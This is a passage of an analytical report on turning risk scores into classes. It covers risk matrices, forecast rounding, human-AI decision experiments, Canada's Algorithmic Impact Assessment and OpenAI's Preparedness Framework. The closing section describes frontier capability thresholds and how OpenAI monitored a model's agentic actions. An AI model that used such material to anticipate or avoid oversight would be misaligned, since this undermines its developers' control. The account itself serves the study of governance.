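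The frequency and severity of real risks are seldom independent. Severe harms tend to be rarer, partly because people work harder to prevent them, and Cox warns that a matrix can then be "worse than useless". *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, a 2×2 matrix in which two low classes make a low risk, one low and one high make a medium risk, and frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and the cut points are at 0.5, a risk with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is low, with a product of 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 is medium, with a product of 0.065. Every medium risk on this line has a smaller product than every low risk, so a panel would rank such pairs more accurately by tossing a coin. The consistent 3×3 matrix avoids this error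 because the product and the lower of the two values both peak in the middle of the line.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, a strong negative relationship of the kind Cox warned about. Even so, every infection in the medium class had a higher calculated risk than every infection in the low class. Range compression was severe, with the low class covering risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. To find a reversal, the researchers had to generate four artificial risks from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in these data.

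Published matrices often fail to meet even the conditions that a good design could satisfy. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reported that most of the papers examined in one review contained inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

### Krisper's 24 problems

Krisper, an engineer at Graz University of Technology, collected 24 problems with risk matrices and grouped them by the step at which they arise.

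| Step | Problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing the factors | missing factors, correlated factors, irrelevant factors, non-linear effects |
| Rating the factors | scales that only give an order, arbitrary numbering, range compression, ambiguous wording, neglected uncertainty, jumps at boundaries, human bias, human inconsistency |
| Combining the ratings | undefined arithmetic, arbitrary operations, one component dominating, neglected correlations |
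| Ranking the results | arbitrary thresholds, inconsistency with the actual risk, incoherence, ties and unclear order, reversals, unknown confidence |
| Deciding | a false impression of benefit, feedback that arrives too late |

Not all 24 problems are specific to classes. Krisper acknowledges that the problems in choosing factors and the late feedback also affect quantitative methods, which also need a threshold for tolerable risk. Some of the problems overlap. For example, range compression at the rating step causes many of the ties at the ranking step.

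Incoherence matters especially to a panel that wants to know whether a safeguard worked. Krisper borrows the idea from finance, where a coherent measure of risk must double when the risk doubles and fall in proportion when someone reduces it. Class codes do neither. With cut points at thirds, a developer who reduces the likelihood of a harm from 0.60 to 0.35 leaves its code at 2, while one who reduces it from 0.34 to 0.32 lowers the code to 1 and halves the product.

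### The defence of the matrix

Practitioners reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of risk matrices. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, argues that a matrix helps a group sort and discuss perhaps 20 or 30 risks, alongside threat assessments, historical data and other inputs. People make decisions about money later, when they evaluate each risk in detail. Talbot also responds to the complaint that ratings bunch in the middle, arguing that organisations have usually dealt with frequent, severe risks already and don't bother to record rare, minor ones.

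This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix as an agenda for a meeting, but Talbot concedes most of the mathematical case. Talbot agrees with Cox's conclusions and says that multiplying likelihood by consequence, as many organisations do, sets matrices up to fail. If the colours are only for sorting and discussion, a panel can't use them to rank risks within a class, divide a budget, measure an improvement or add risks up. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standards body ISO, which lists as a limitation of matrices that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. A panel therefore can't use the colours to compare an AI system that has twenty low risks with one that has a single medium risk.

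There is little evidence that matrices improve discussion. Talbot notes that successful organisations use them every day, but reports no evidence linking their use to an organisation's long-term survival. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix to start a discussion and "inform, but not drive" decisions. That seems right when a panel has nothing better, but if its evaluators already have likelihood and severity estimates, the panel could discuss those directly.

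Better designs remove some of the faults. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studied risk communication, designed a matrix whose cells get larger as the risk increases, and the UK used this layout in its 2020 National Risk Register. According to the centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, people who used the matrix got only 11 of 18 comparison questions right.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) addresses a fault in weather warnings that also applies to AI harms. Suppose a warning requires at least a 10 percent chance of weather in one severity class. Forecast A gives a 9 percent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather, and forecast B gives an 11 percent chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. Only B triggers a warning, although A has a 27 percent chance of at least moderate weather. Taggart and Wilke fix this by nesting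 the classes. Forecasters judge the chances of "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme" weather, and issue the highest warning that any of these produces. More likely or more severe weather can then never lower the warning. But forecasters need probabilities to use this matrix, so the method works best for evaluators who already have them.

### Turning classes back into numbers

Sometimes people convert scores into classes and then need numbers again. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a team at IBM, describes a tool that helps companies choose AI models. In one example, a language model receives an average risk score of 52 percent and labels the risk "Medium". The tool later combines the prioritised risks with evaluation results to estimate a total risk value for each candidate model.

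If the classes have declared boundaries, an analyst can at least test how much the conversion matters. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. In 1,429 cases, nobody could know whether the patient would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or another medical crisis had intervened. Three to five experts per patient estimated the chance of recovery by choosing one of seven classes: zero, up to 1 percent, 1 to 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 25, 25 to 50, and above 50 percent.

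The researchers replaced each class with the upper end of its interval, using 75 percent for the open top class, and averaged these values across the experts. They then measured how far several statistical models' predictions were from these averages, and repeated the measurement with the lower ends and the midpoints.

| Model | Mean error, lower values | Middle values | Upper values |
|---|---|---|---|
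| Neural network trained on known outcomes only | 0.438 | 0.424 | 0.410 |
| Same network, moderately fitted to the experts | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| Same network, strongly fitted to the experts | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.053 |

Changing the values moved the mean error by between 0.008 and 0.028 across all seven models tested this way, and the models stayed in the same order. The choice of values barely affected the main comparison, because training on the experts' estimates reduced the error by at least 0.2 whichever values the researchers used. However, they rescored the same predictions without retraining the models on the other values, so the test measures only how the values affect evaluation.

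The scale also helped because most ratings fell in its two lowest classes, which together span one percentage point, whereas three equal classes would each span 33.

Even with the narrow classes used by Shen and colleagues, how the classes are converted to numbers can matter for an individual patient. Shen and colleagues describe a 1 percent chance of recovery as a clinically important threshold. If two experts choose "up to 1 percent" and a third chooses "1 to 5 percent", the average is 0.3 percent using the lower bound of each class, 1.3 percent using the midpoints and 2.3 percent using the upper bounds. The researchers avoided this problem by sorting patients according to the experts' original classes. In 686 of the 1,429 cases, the experts disagreed about whether the patient's chance was above the threshold, which a single average would have hidden.

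A ranking can also pass this kind of test and still be wrong. Systems X and Y average 33 and 45 with the lower values, 50 and 61 with the middle values, and 67 and 78 with the upper values. Y ranks higher every time, although X's mean score is 17 points higher. This happens because the test puts every rating at the same position in its class, whereas X's scores were all near the top of their class and Y's two high scores were near the bottom of theirs. A stricter test lets each rating lie anywhere in its class. X's average could then be anywhere from 33 to 67 and Y's from 45 to 78. These ranges overlap, so it is impossible to tell from the classes which system has the greater impact.

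## Controlled experiments and forecasting data: how people use words, classes and numbers

Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal reader never does better with a class than with the score behind it. Real readers misjudge numbers and overrule good advice, so only data can show how much they lose when they see a class instead of a score, and whether some of them gain. Some researchers round numerical judgments into classes and measure how much accuracy is lost. Others give people words, classes or numbers and compare their decisions.

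### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measures the loss most directly. It uses forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters gave percentage probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

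Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a president a 60 percent chance of losing power scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the president loses power and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

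The formula also predicts how much rounding worsens a forecaster's score. If events rated at probability p happen that often, rounding the forecast to its class midpoint m raises the expected score by (p − m)². With three equal classes, a well-founded forecast of 1 percent is rounded to 16.7 percent, and its expected score more than triples, from 0.010 to 0.034. A forecast of 40 percent is rounded to 50 percent, which raises its expected score only from 0.24 to 0.25.

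The researchers rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its class under four schemes from intelligence work. The first scheme has two classes, which is all that a phrase like "we judge" conveys. The second has three, for low, moderate and high confidence. The third has seven equal classes, and the fourth has the seven unequal classes that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends, of which the lowest and highest are only about 5 percentage points wide. The table shows the average rise in the Brier score.

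| Forecasters | Score before rounding | Seven official classes | Seven equal classes | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

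The averages for superforecasters look very large because they give a lot of weight to questions that superforecasters got almost exactly right, where a tiny score can easily double or triple. The median is a better guide. With three classes, the median loss was 7 percent for all forecasters and 55 percent for superforecasters. Classes discard more information from better forecasters, which fits the mathematical result that reliable scores have more information to lose.

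The position of the cut points mattered a great deal. For superforecasters, going from three equal classes to seven cut the average loss to about a sixth, and replacing the seven equal classes with the official ones reduced the remaining loss to about a sixth. The official scheme works well because its end classes are narrow enough to separate 2 percent from 12 percent.

Rounding improved some forecasts. When the researchers put forecasts near 0 or 100 percent into seven equal classes, the median score across all forecasters improved by 0.5 percent, although the average got 3.4 percent worse. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improved by 7.5 percent. This is probably because of overconfidence, since someone who says 0 percent too readily does better when rounding moves the forecast to 7 percent. Superforecasters lost accuracy with rounding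 in every part of the scale.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many classes people's judgments can support, by increasing the number until rounding caused no detectable loss of accuracy. The average was 6.1 classes per question, and 42 percent of the questions supported more than seven. Individual superforecasters averaged 11.3. But in their regression, the estimate for an untrained person who worked alone and was otherwise average was only about three. An hour of training in probability added roughly 0.7 of a class and teamwork 0.4, while education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference.

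That estimate of three is the best support in these data for the classes low, intermediate and high, but it is a minimum. The method detects a loss only if it stands out in one person's forecasts, so people tend to get higher estimates simply because they answered more questions.

Barbara Mellers, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that in geopolitical forecasting, using words or overly coarse scales discards the beliefs of the most accurate people. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, which matters to any panel that deals with catastrophes.

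The main uncertainty for an impact panel is which row of the table applies. The tournament questions closed an average of 76 days after a forecast was made, and all of them were resolved. AI impact evaluations often concern effects over several years, and nobody may ever learn the true score. Without that feedback, it is hard to know whether evaluators resemble superforecasters, who lose a great deal when their forecasts are rounded into three classes, or untrained individuals, who lose about 6 percent. The study also measures only the information that rounding discards. It did not show the rounded forecasts to readers or test how they interpreted the labels.

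### What readers take a word to mean

Misunderstood words can distort an estimate more than rounding does. Friedman and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Rounding 30 percent to the midpoint of the lowest third would have changed the estimate by 13 points, while Kennedy's interpretation of the phrase raised it by more than 20, to above 50 percent.

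Publishing definitions of probability terms only partly prevents readers from misinterpreting them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, defines each of its terms as a probability range; "very likely", for example, means at least 90 percent. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these terms on lay people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. When the numerical range appeared beside the word, readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the terms better. The pattern was similar across the samples, so it is unlikely to be specific to English or to one group of readers.

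*Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and combinations of the two. People sending and receiving a probability agreed more closely when they used numbers than when they used words alone.

Specialists who use the same scale every week may learn its definitions better than lay readers do. But the everyday meaning of "intermediate impact" is even less settled than that of "likely", so a panel should at least see the range beside the label, though the range still can't distinguish system C from system D.

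A class can also leave it unclear what is being measured. In 2017, US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It explained fourteen terms for probability, but the key judgments used none of them and gave levels of confidence instead. Confidence is supposed to describe how well supported a judgment is, while probability describes how likely it is to be true. Friedman and colleagues observe that many analysts use the two interchangeably. "High" in an AI impact evaluation can cause the same confusion, because one panel member may read it as severe harm and another as strong evidence of harm.

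### Readers who make their own classes, and labels that help

Readers who are given numbers don't always use them. *The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) reports experiments with 1,851 participants in all, who summarized graded evidence such as conflicting scientific reports. They tended to sort the evidence into two sides and compare the sides, without giving enough weight to how strong each piece was.

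Suppose five reviewers rate an AI system's effect on workers from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial), and their ratings are −5, −5, +1, +1 and +1. The average is −1.4, on the harmful side of the scale. But three of the five ratings are positive, so a reader with this bias may form a mildly favourable impression.

This weakens the case for scores, since some readers will turn them into classes anyway. But a panel that has all five scores can still notice the mistake, perhaps because one member points out the two ratings of −5. If the evaluator had passed on only "harmful, harmful, beneficial, beneficial, beneficial", the panel could not have corrected it.

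Labels can also make people pay more attention to numbers. *Bringing Meaning to Numbers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments in which people used numerical information about quality to make judgments and choices about health care. People gave this information more weight when lines divided the scale into categories with evaluative labels such as "poor" or "good". The same effect is plausible for impact scores, because even an expert may not know whether 64 on a new scale of social impact is alarming, and will find it easier to rely on something more familiar.

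But the labels in these experiments accompanied the numbers. The results therefore support printing "64, intermediate" instead of "64", but not printing "intermediate" alone. Giving a number more weight is also not always an improvement. If the labels make readers more sensitive to the line between "intermediate" and "high", readers may overreact to the 5 points between D and E.

### Three classes from an AI fact-checker

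Until recently, few experiments gave some people an exact score and others a class made from the same score, then checked who decided better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) did this with an AI fact-checker. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no web access. It gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers calibrated so that about 70 percent of the statements with a probability of 0.7 were true.

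First, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's exact probability. From these 45,030 judgments, the researchers estimated how often people are right at each level of the AI's probability. They then calculated that the two cut points that would preserve the most accuracy were 0.40 and 0.68. In the resulting three-class "stoplight" design, people saw only the average probability for the class, which was 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81.

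In the second stage, new participants judged eight statements under each of five designs, which produced about 16,000 judgments per design. People were right 68.9 percent of the time without the AI's help, 72.3 percent when they saw the exact probability and 72.5 percent when they saw the stoplight. The difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.72). The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 1.4 points, so it rules out a large loss from the stoplight's three classes but not a small one. The classes did not save time either, since people spent about 45 seconds on a statement with both the stoplight and the exact probability.

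The three classes reduced accuracy so little because the graph of people's accuracy against the AI's probability was close to three straight lines joined end to end. Where the graph is straight, people's average accuracy over a range of probabilities equals their accuracy at the average probability, so telling them only the average does not reduce accuracy. Accuracy falls only if the line bends within a class, and the researchers had placed the cut points near the bends.

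People also left much of the AI's information unused, and extra detail in advice helps little when readers overrule it. Whenever the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information. In the first stage, 29 percent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

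This is good evidence that three classes can be enough for a yes-or-no decision, which the theory also allows. But the stoplight's cut points came from tens of thousands of decisions with known answers, and people saw a number for each class, to avoid any effect of wording. Most impact classes lack these advantages, as when an evaluator divides a scale at 33 and 67 and writes "intermediate". The participants were also lay people who judged one statement at a time, so the experiment cannot show how a panel would rank systems or divide a budget.

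The format of the advice may matter less as AI models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be barely more accurate on this task than the AI alone.

### Loan specialists who did better with a class

Professionals in another experiment did better with two classes than with the full score. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience reviewed real loan applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. They earned 10 cents each time they approved someone who had repaid on time or rejected someone who had not. Everyone made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order.

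| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's score from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The message about 50 beat the full score by 4 points. Adjusting for differences between the applications in each condition reduces the advantage to 2.9 points, which is still statistically significant. Specialists were also about 3 seconds faster per application with this message than with the score. They still fell well short of the 82 percent they could have reached by always following the AI.

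Giving people less information can improve their decisions. Suppose a specialist distrusts the AI and approves a doubtful applicant only if the score is at least 60, when the best cut point is 50. With exact scores, the specialist wrongly rejects applicants who score between 50 and 60. If the specialist learns only that the score is above 50, and scores above 50 average 75, the specialist approves these applicants too, because the class groups them with higher-scoring applicants whom the specialist would approve anyway.

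Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the full score is best for a reader who combines information correctly. Under mild assumptions, a suitable cut point always does better than the full score for a biased reader if the designer knows that reader's own opinion of the case. Designers rarely know it. When they don't, the best single cut point is usually close to the score at which someone who saw only the AI's score would change their decision. In this experiment that score was 50, because both kinds of mistake were penalized equally.

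The benefit depended entirely on the cut point. Two-class messages with a cut point at 30 or 70 did no better than no AI advice, and slightly worse than the full score. Evaluators who cut a scale into equal thirds without a decision in mind therefore risk losing this benefit. They also cannot rely on readers to choose the right cut point, since many of the specialists said they would like one above 50. Given a choice of format, 69 specialists preferred the full score, 45 a two-class message and 35 no AI.

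No single cut point suited everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong used the specialists' past decisions to predict who would do best with which message. They estimate that about 45 percent of the specialists should have had a cut point other than 50, and that personal cut points would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. A panel that discusses one shared document cannot easily give each member different classes.

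### Why the two experiments disagree

Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge that their result is the opposite of the fact-checking result. The most likely explanation is that the fact-checkers had information the AI lacked and the loan specialists did not. The AI in the loan experiment had everything in the application, and the specialists' opinions added nothing to its score. A specialist who disagreed with the AI should therefore have followed it every time, so any message that made people follow it more often was likely to help. The fact-checkers could find things out for themselves. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, they were still right 62 percent of the time.

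*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems. For cases where a person and an AI disagree, it compares the person's choices with those of an ideal decision maker who has the same information. It divides the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

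To separate reliance from discrimination, they calculate how well the ideal decision maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. Suppose the ideal decision maker would be right 80 percent of the time, or 78 percent under that restriction, and the real person is right 71 percent of the time. Reliance then accounts for 2 points of the shortfall and discrimination for 7. A persuasive label might recover the 2 points, but it is less likely to recover the 7 because it removes differences between cases that the person needs in order to judge when to trust the AI.

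An impact panel probably resembles the fact-checkers more than the loan specialists in this respect, because organisers convene experts for knowledge that the evaluation leaves out, such as how a hospital would really use a diagnostic system. If that knowledge adds a lot, the experts need to see how strong the evaluation's result is so that they can weigh it against what they know. A well-placed class could improve their decisions if their knowledge adds little and they overrule the evaluation anyway. Neither experiment included group discussion, so neither can show whether it would correct or reinforce such mistakes.

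### Advice that stays silent on some cases

Another way to simplify advice is to give it only where it is likely to help. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models an algorithm that can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. A manager who has other information about the applicant then decides.

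For each applicant, the manager could decide to hire or reject after each of the three messages, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation to hire never causes a manager to reject an applicant, and that a recommendation not to hire never causes a manager to hire one. Four patterns remain, and they differ only in what the manager would decide without a recommendation and whether the manager would follow a recommendation to do the opposite.

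A recommendation therefore makes a difference only if the manager would otherwise have decided differently and is willing to follow it. So the algorithm that would make the best decisions by itself is not necessarily the best adviser. It may give excellent advice on cases the manager would have got right anyway, and poor advice on the cases where the manager needs help.

In an online hiring game, 1,083 lay people each made 25 decisions. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of those in sales and 40 percent of those in communications. Someone who made the best use of either the job or the personality type alone would have been right 76 percent of the time.

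| Advice | Advice for types A, B, C, D and E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none for any type | 69.5% |
| Predictive | reject, hire, hire, hire, hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | reject, hire, hire, hire, reject | 81.6% |
| Triage | reject, none, none, hire, hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | reject, none, none, hire, reject | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm gave the advice that would have been most accurate if followed automatically. The complementary algorithm ignored engineering applicants, because participants already knew they were good, and tailored its advice to the other two jobs. This changed only the recommendation for type E but raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Participants often overruled the advice when a type E applicant wanted an engineering job, and they were right to.

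The evidence for withholding advice is more mixed. Withholding it on types B and C improved on the predictive algorithm by 2.6 points but did not improve on the complementary algorithm. An ideal decision maker would have done best with complementary triage, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people decide less well when advice becomes too complicated.

This experiment tested only coarse advice, so it shows which simple messages work best but not whether they work better than detailed ones. No group learned the personality type itself, which would have been at least as useful to an ideal decision maker as the coarse advice. Participants also had a chart showing exactly how job, personality and ability were related, which no impact panel will have.

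The principle does apply to the choice of cut points. Suppose every member of a panel already knows that an AI system which controls a power grid without human supervision has a high impact. They learn nothing from a cut point that separates such systems from all others. A cut point that divides the cases they are unsure about is more useful, even if the resulting classes describe the whole list less accurately.

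The benefits also depended on whether people understood the advice. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly, even though they had an explanation of it. The differences between the algorithms were clearer among participants who answered every question correctly. Among the rest, the results were mostly too noisy to show any difference.

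## Scales in use: how real AI assessments set and change their classes

The researchers in the loan experiment could tell which cut point worked because they knew which applicants had repaid. Governments and AI companies have to set their cut points without knowing the right answers. Canada's government adds up points from a questionnaire. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, combine test results with judgment, and auditors who use the Impact-AI method go from interviews to colours without any score. (The EU AI Act also has risk classes, but they follow from legal definitions rather than scores.)

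### Canada's four impact levels

A Canadian federal department that wants to automate an administrative decision must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
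|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests and how easily the department could reverse a decision. They contribute at most 52 points, slightly fewer than the data questions, which cover topics such as personal information and security classification. A system that handles sensitive data can therefore get the same total as one whose decisions do lasting damage, even though their effects on people are quite different.

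The level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0 to 25 percent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100. The four ranges are equal in width, even though important duties depend on the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review for Levels II, III and IV, but not for Level I. The type of review and the extent of human involvement in decisions also vary with the level.

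The published ranges have small gaps. A raw score of 43 is 25.4 percent of 169, which is above the range for Level I and below the range for Level II. Scores of 85, 86, 127 and 128 fall into similar gaps. The online questionnaire calculates the level automatically, presumably by rounding, but the ranges alone don't determine the level for these scores.

Departments can also earn up to 77 points for mitigation measures such as consultation, audit trails and data quality checks. A department that earns at least 80 percent of these points may deduct 15 percent from its raw score. Since 80 percent of 77 is 61.6, it needs 62 points, and with 61 it gets no deduction. The table shows four cases.

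| Raw score | Mitigation score | Score after any deduction | Percentage | Level | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 61 | 48 | 28.4% | II | yes |
| 48 | 62 | 40.8 | 24.1% | I | no |
| 129 | 61 | 129 | 76.3% | IV | yes |
| 149 | 62 | 126.7 | 74.9% | III | yes |

For the system with a raw score of 48, one extra mitigation point lowers the score by 7.2 points and removes the peer review requirement. If the deduction grew steadily with the mitigation score, that extra point would lower the score by only about 0.1. At the top of the scale, a system with a raw score of 149 can be in Level III while one with 129 is in Level IV, because the first has one more mitigation point.

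The deduction can lower the level of any system with a raw score of 44 to 49, 87 to 99 or 129 to 149. These ranges widen as scores rise because the deduction is 15 percent of the raw score.

Some deduction seems reasonable, since a well-protected system probably does less harm than an unprotected one. But departments score their own safeguards. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the Canadian process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools from Dubai and Ghana. A department whose system scores just above the line between Levels I and II can therefore avoid peer review by giving itself credit for safeguards, even though a reviewer might have found that they do not work.

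The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that an unknown risk is scored as if it were the lowest one listed. A system with 40 points would stay in Level I even if the correct answers to its unknown risk questions would add just 4 points and move it to Level II.

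Departments first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when they know least about the system, so this rule probably makes the early levels too low. They must complete it again before the system goes into production, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Putting the required safeguards in place does not change the level until the department completes a new assessment.

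Canada requires departments to publish their final results, including the numbers behind the class, in English and French on a government website. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a claims workload lists an impact level of 1, a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. If the maximum was 169, as it is now, the raw score is 17.8 percent, and the system would need 14 more points to be clearly in Level II, which readers could not tell from the level alone.

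Comparisons over time are less reliable. OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a catalogue entry, describes a version with 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions; the current version has 65 and 41. An older edition of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has the same four percentage ranges as the current one. Because the questions changed but the ranges did not, a system could in principle change level between versions without any change in what it does. A panel comparing old and new assessments would need the individual answers to check whether this had happened.

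### Why OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track catastrophic risks from its models. It rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. According to a summary in the policy archive AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a model's risk level could limit both its development and its deployment.

*GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which it released that year, in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for the other three. The overall rating was the highest of the four, so GPT-4o was rated medium.

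The word "borderline" disappeared at that last step. A model with four solid medium ratings would also have been medium overall, despite being more worrying than GPT-4o in every area. OpenAI could have released GPT-4o whether its persuasion rating was low or medium, because it held back a model only if it passed the high threshold, and only until safeguards brought its rating down to medium.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because, according to the change log in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they "were not operationally involved" in the company's work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the two remaining thresholds, High and Critical, to specific commitments. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development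 until it had specified those safeguards.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework at the same time because it did not fit the company's criteria. The framework now tracked only capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI had thus dropped both the class and the category of GPT-4o's borderline rating within a year.

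| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle for a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
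| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | fully automates AI research |

These are action thresholds, so knowing a model's class is enough to check OpenAI's duties. The classes are less useful for following gradual progress, because a model far below High and one just below it now share an unnamed bottom class. The old "medium" might have given some warning that a model was approaching High.

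To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, rather than a single score. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. The group receives the results in a report and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for closer investigation, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. Company leaders then accept or reject the group's recommendations about safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its evaluations for each category with major releases, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them.

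*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework requests evaluations but does not strictly require them, and lets the chief executive decide who carries them out and with what resources. It also finds that the framework gives low priority to 21 of the 24 risk categories in a widely used catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel that sees no High or Critical rating therefore cannot conclude that a model is safe in areas such as discrimination or false information, which OpenAI's classes do not cover.

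### Astra and the line between High and Critical

OpenAI first had to deal with the Critical threshold in August 2026, while developing a model called Astra. It had rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

Before the final rating, OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor the model's actions wherever it worked as an agent. "Cannot rule out Critical" became in effect an extra class between High and Critical. OpenAI was cautious in the same way as the safeguards panel that acted on system D, which scored just below 67. But OpenAI published no probability, so outsiders cannot tell how likely a Critical rating had to be before the company acted.

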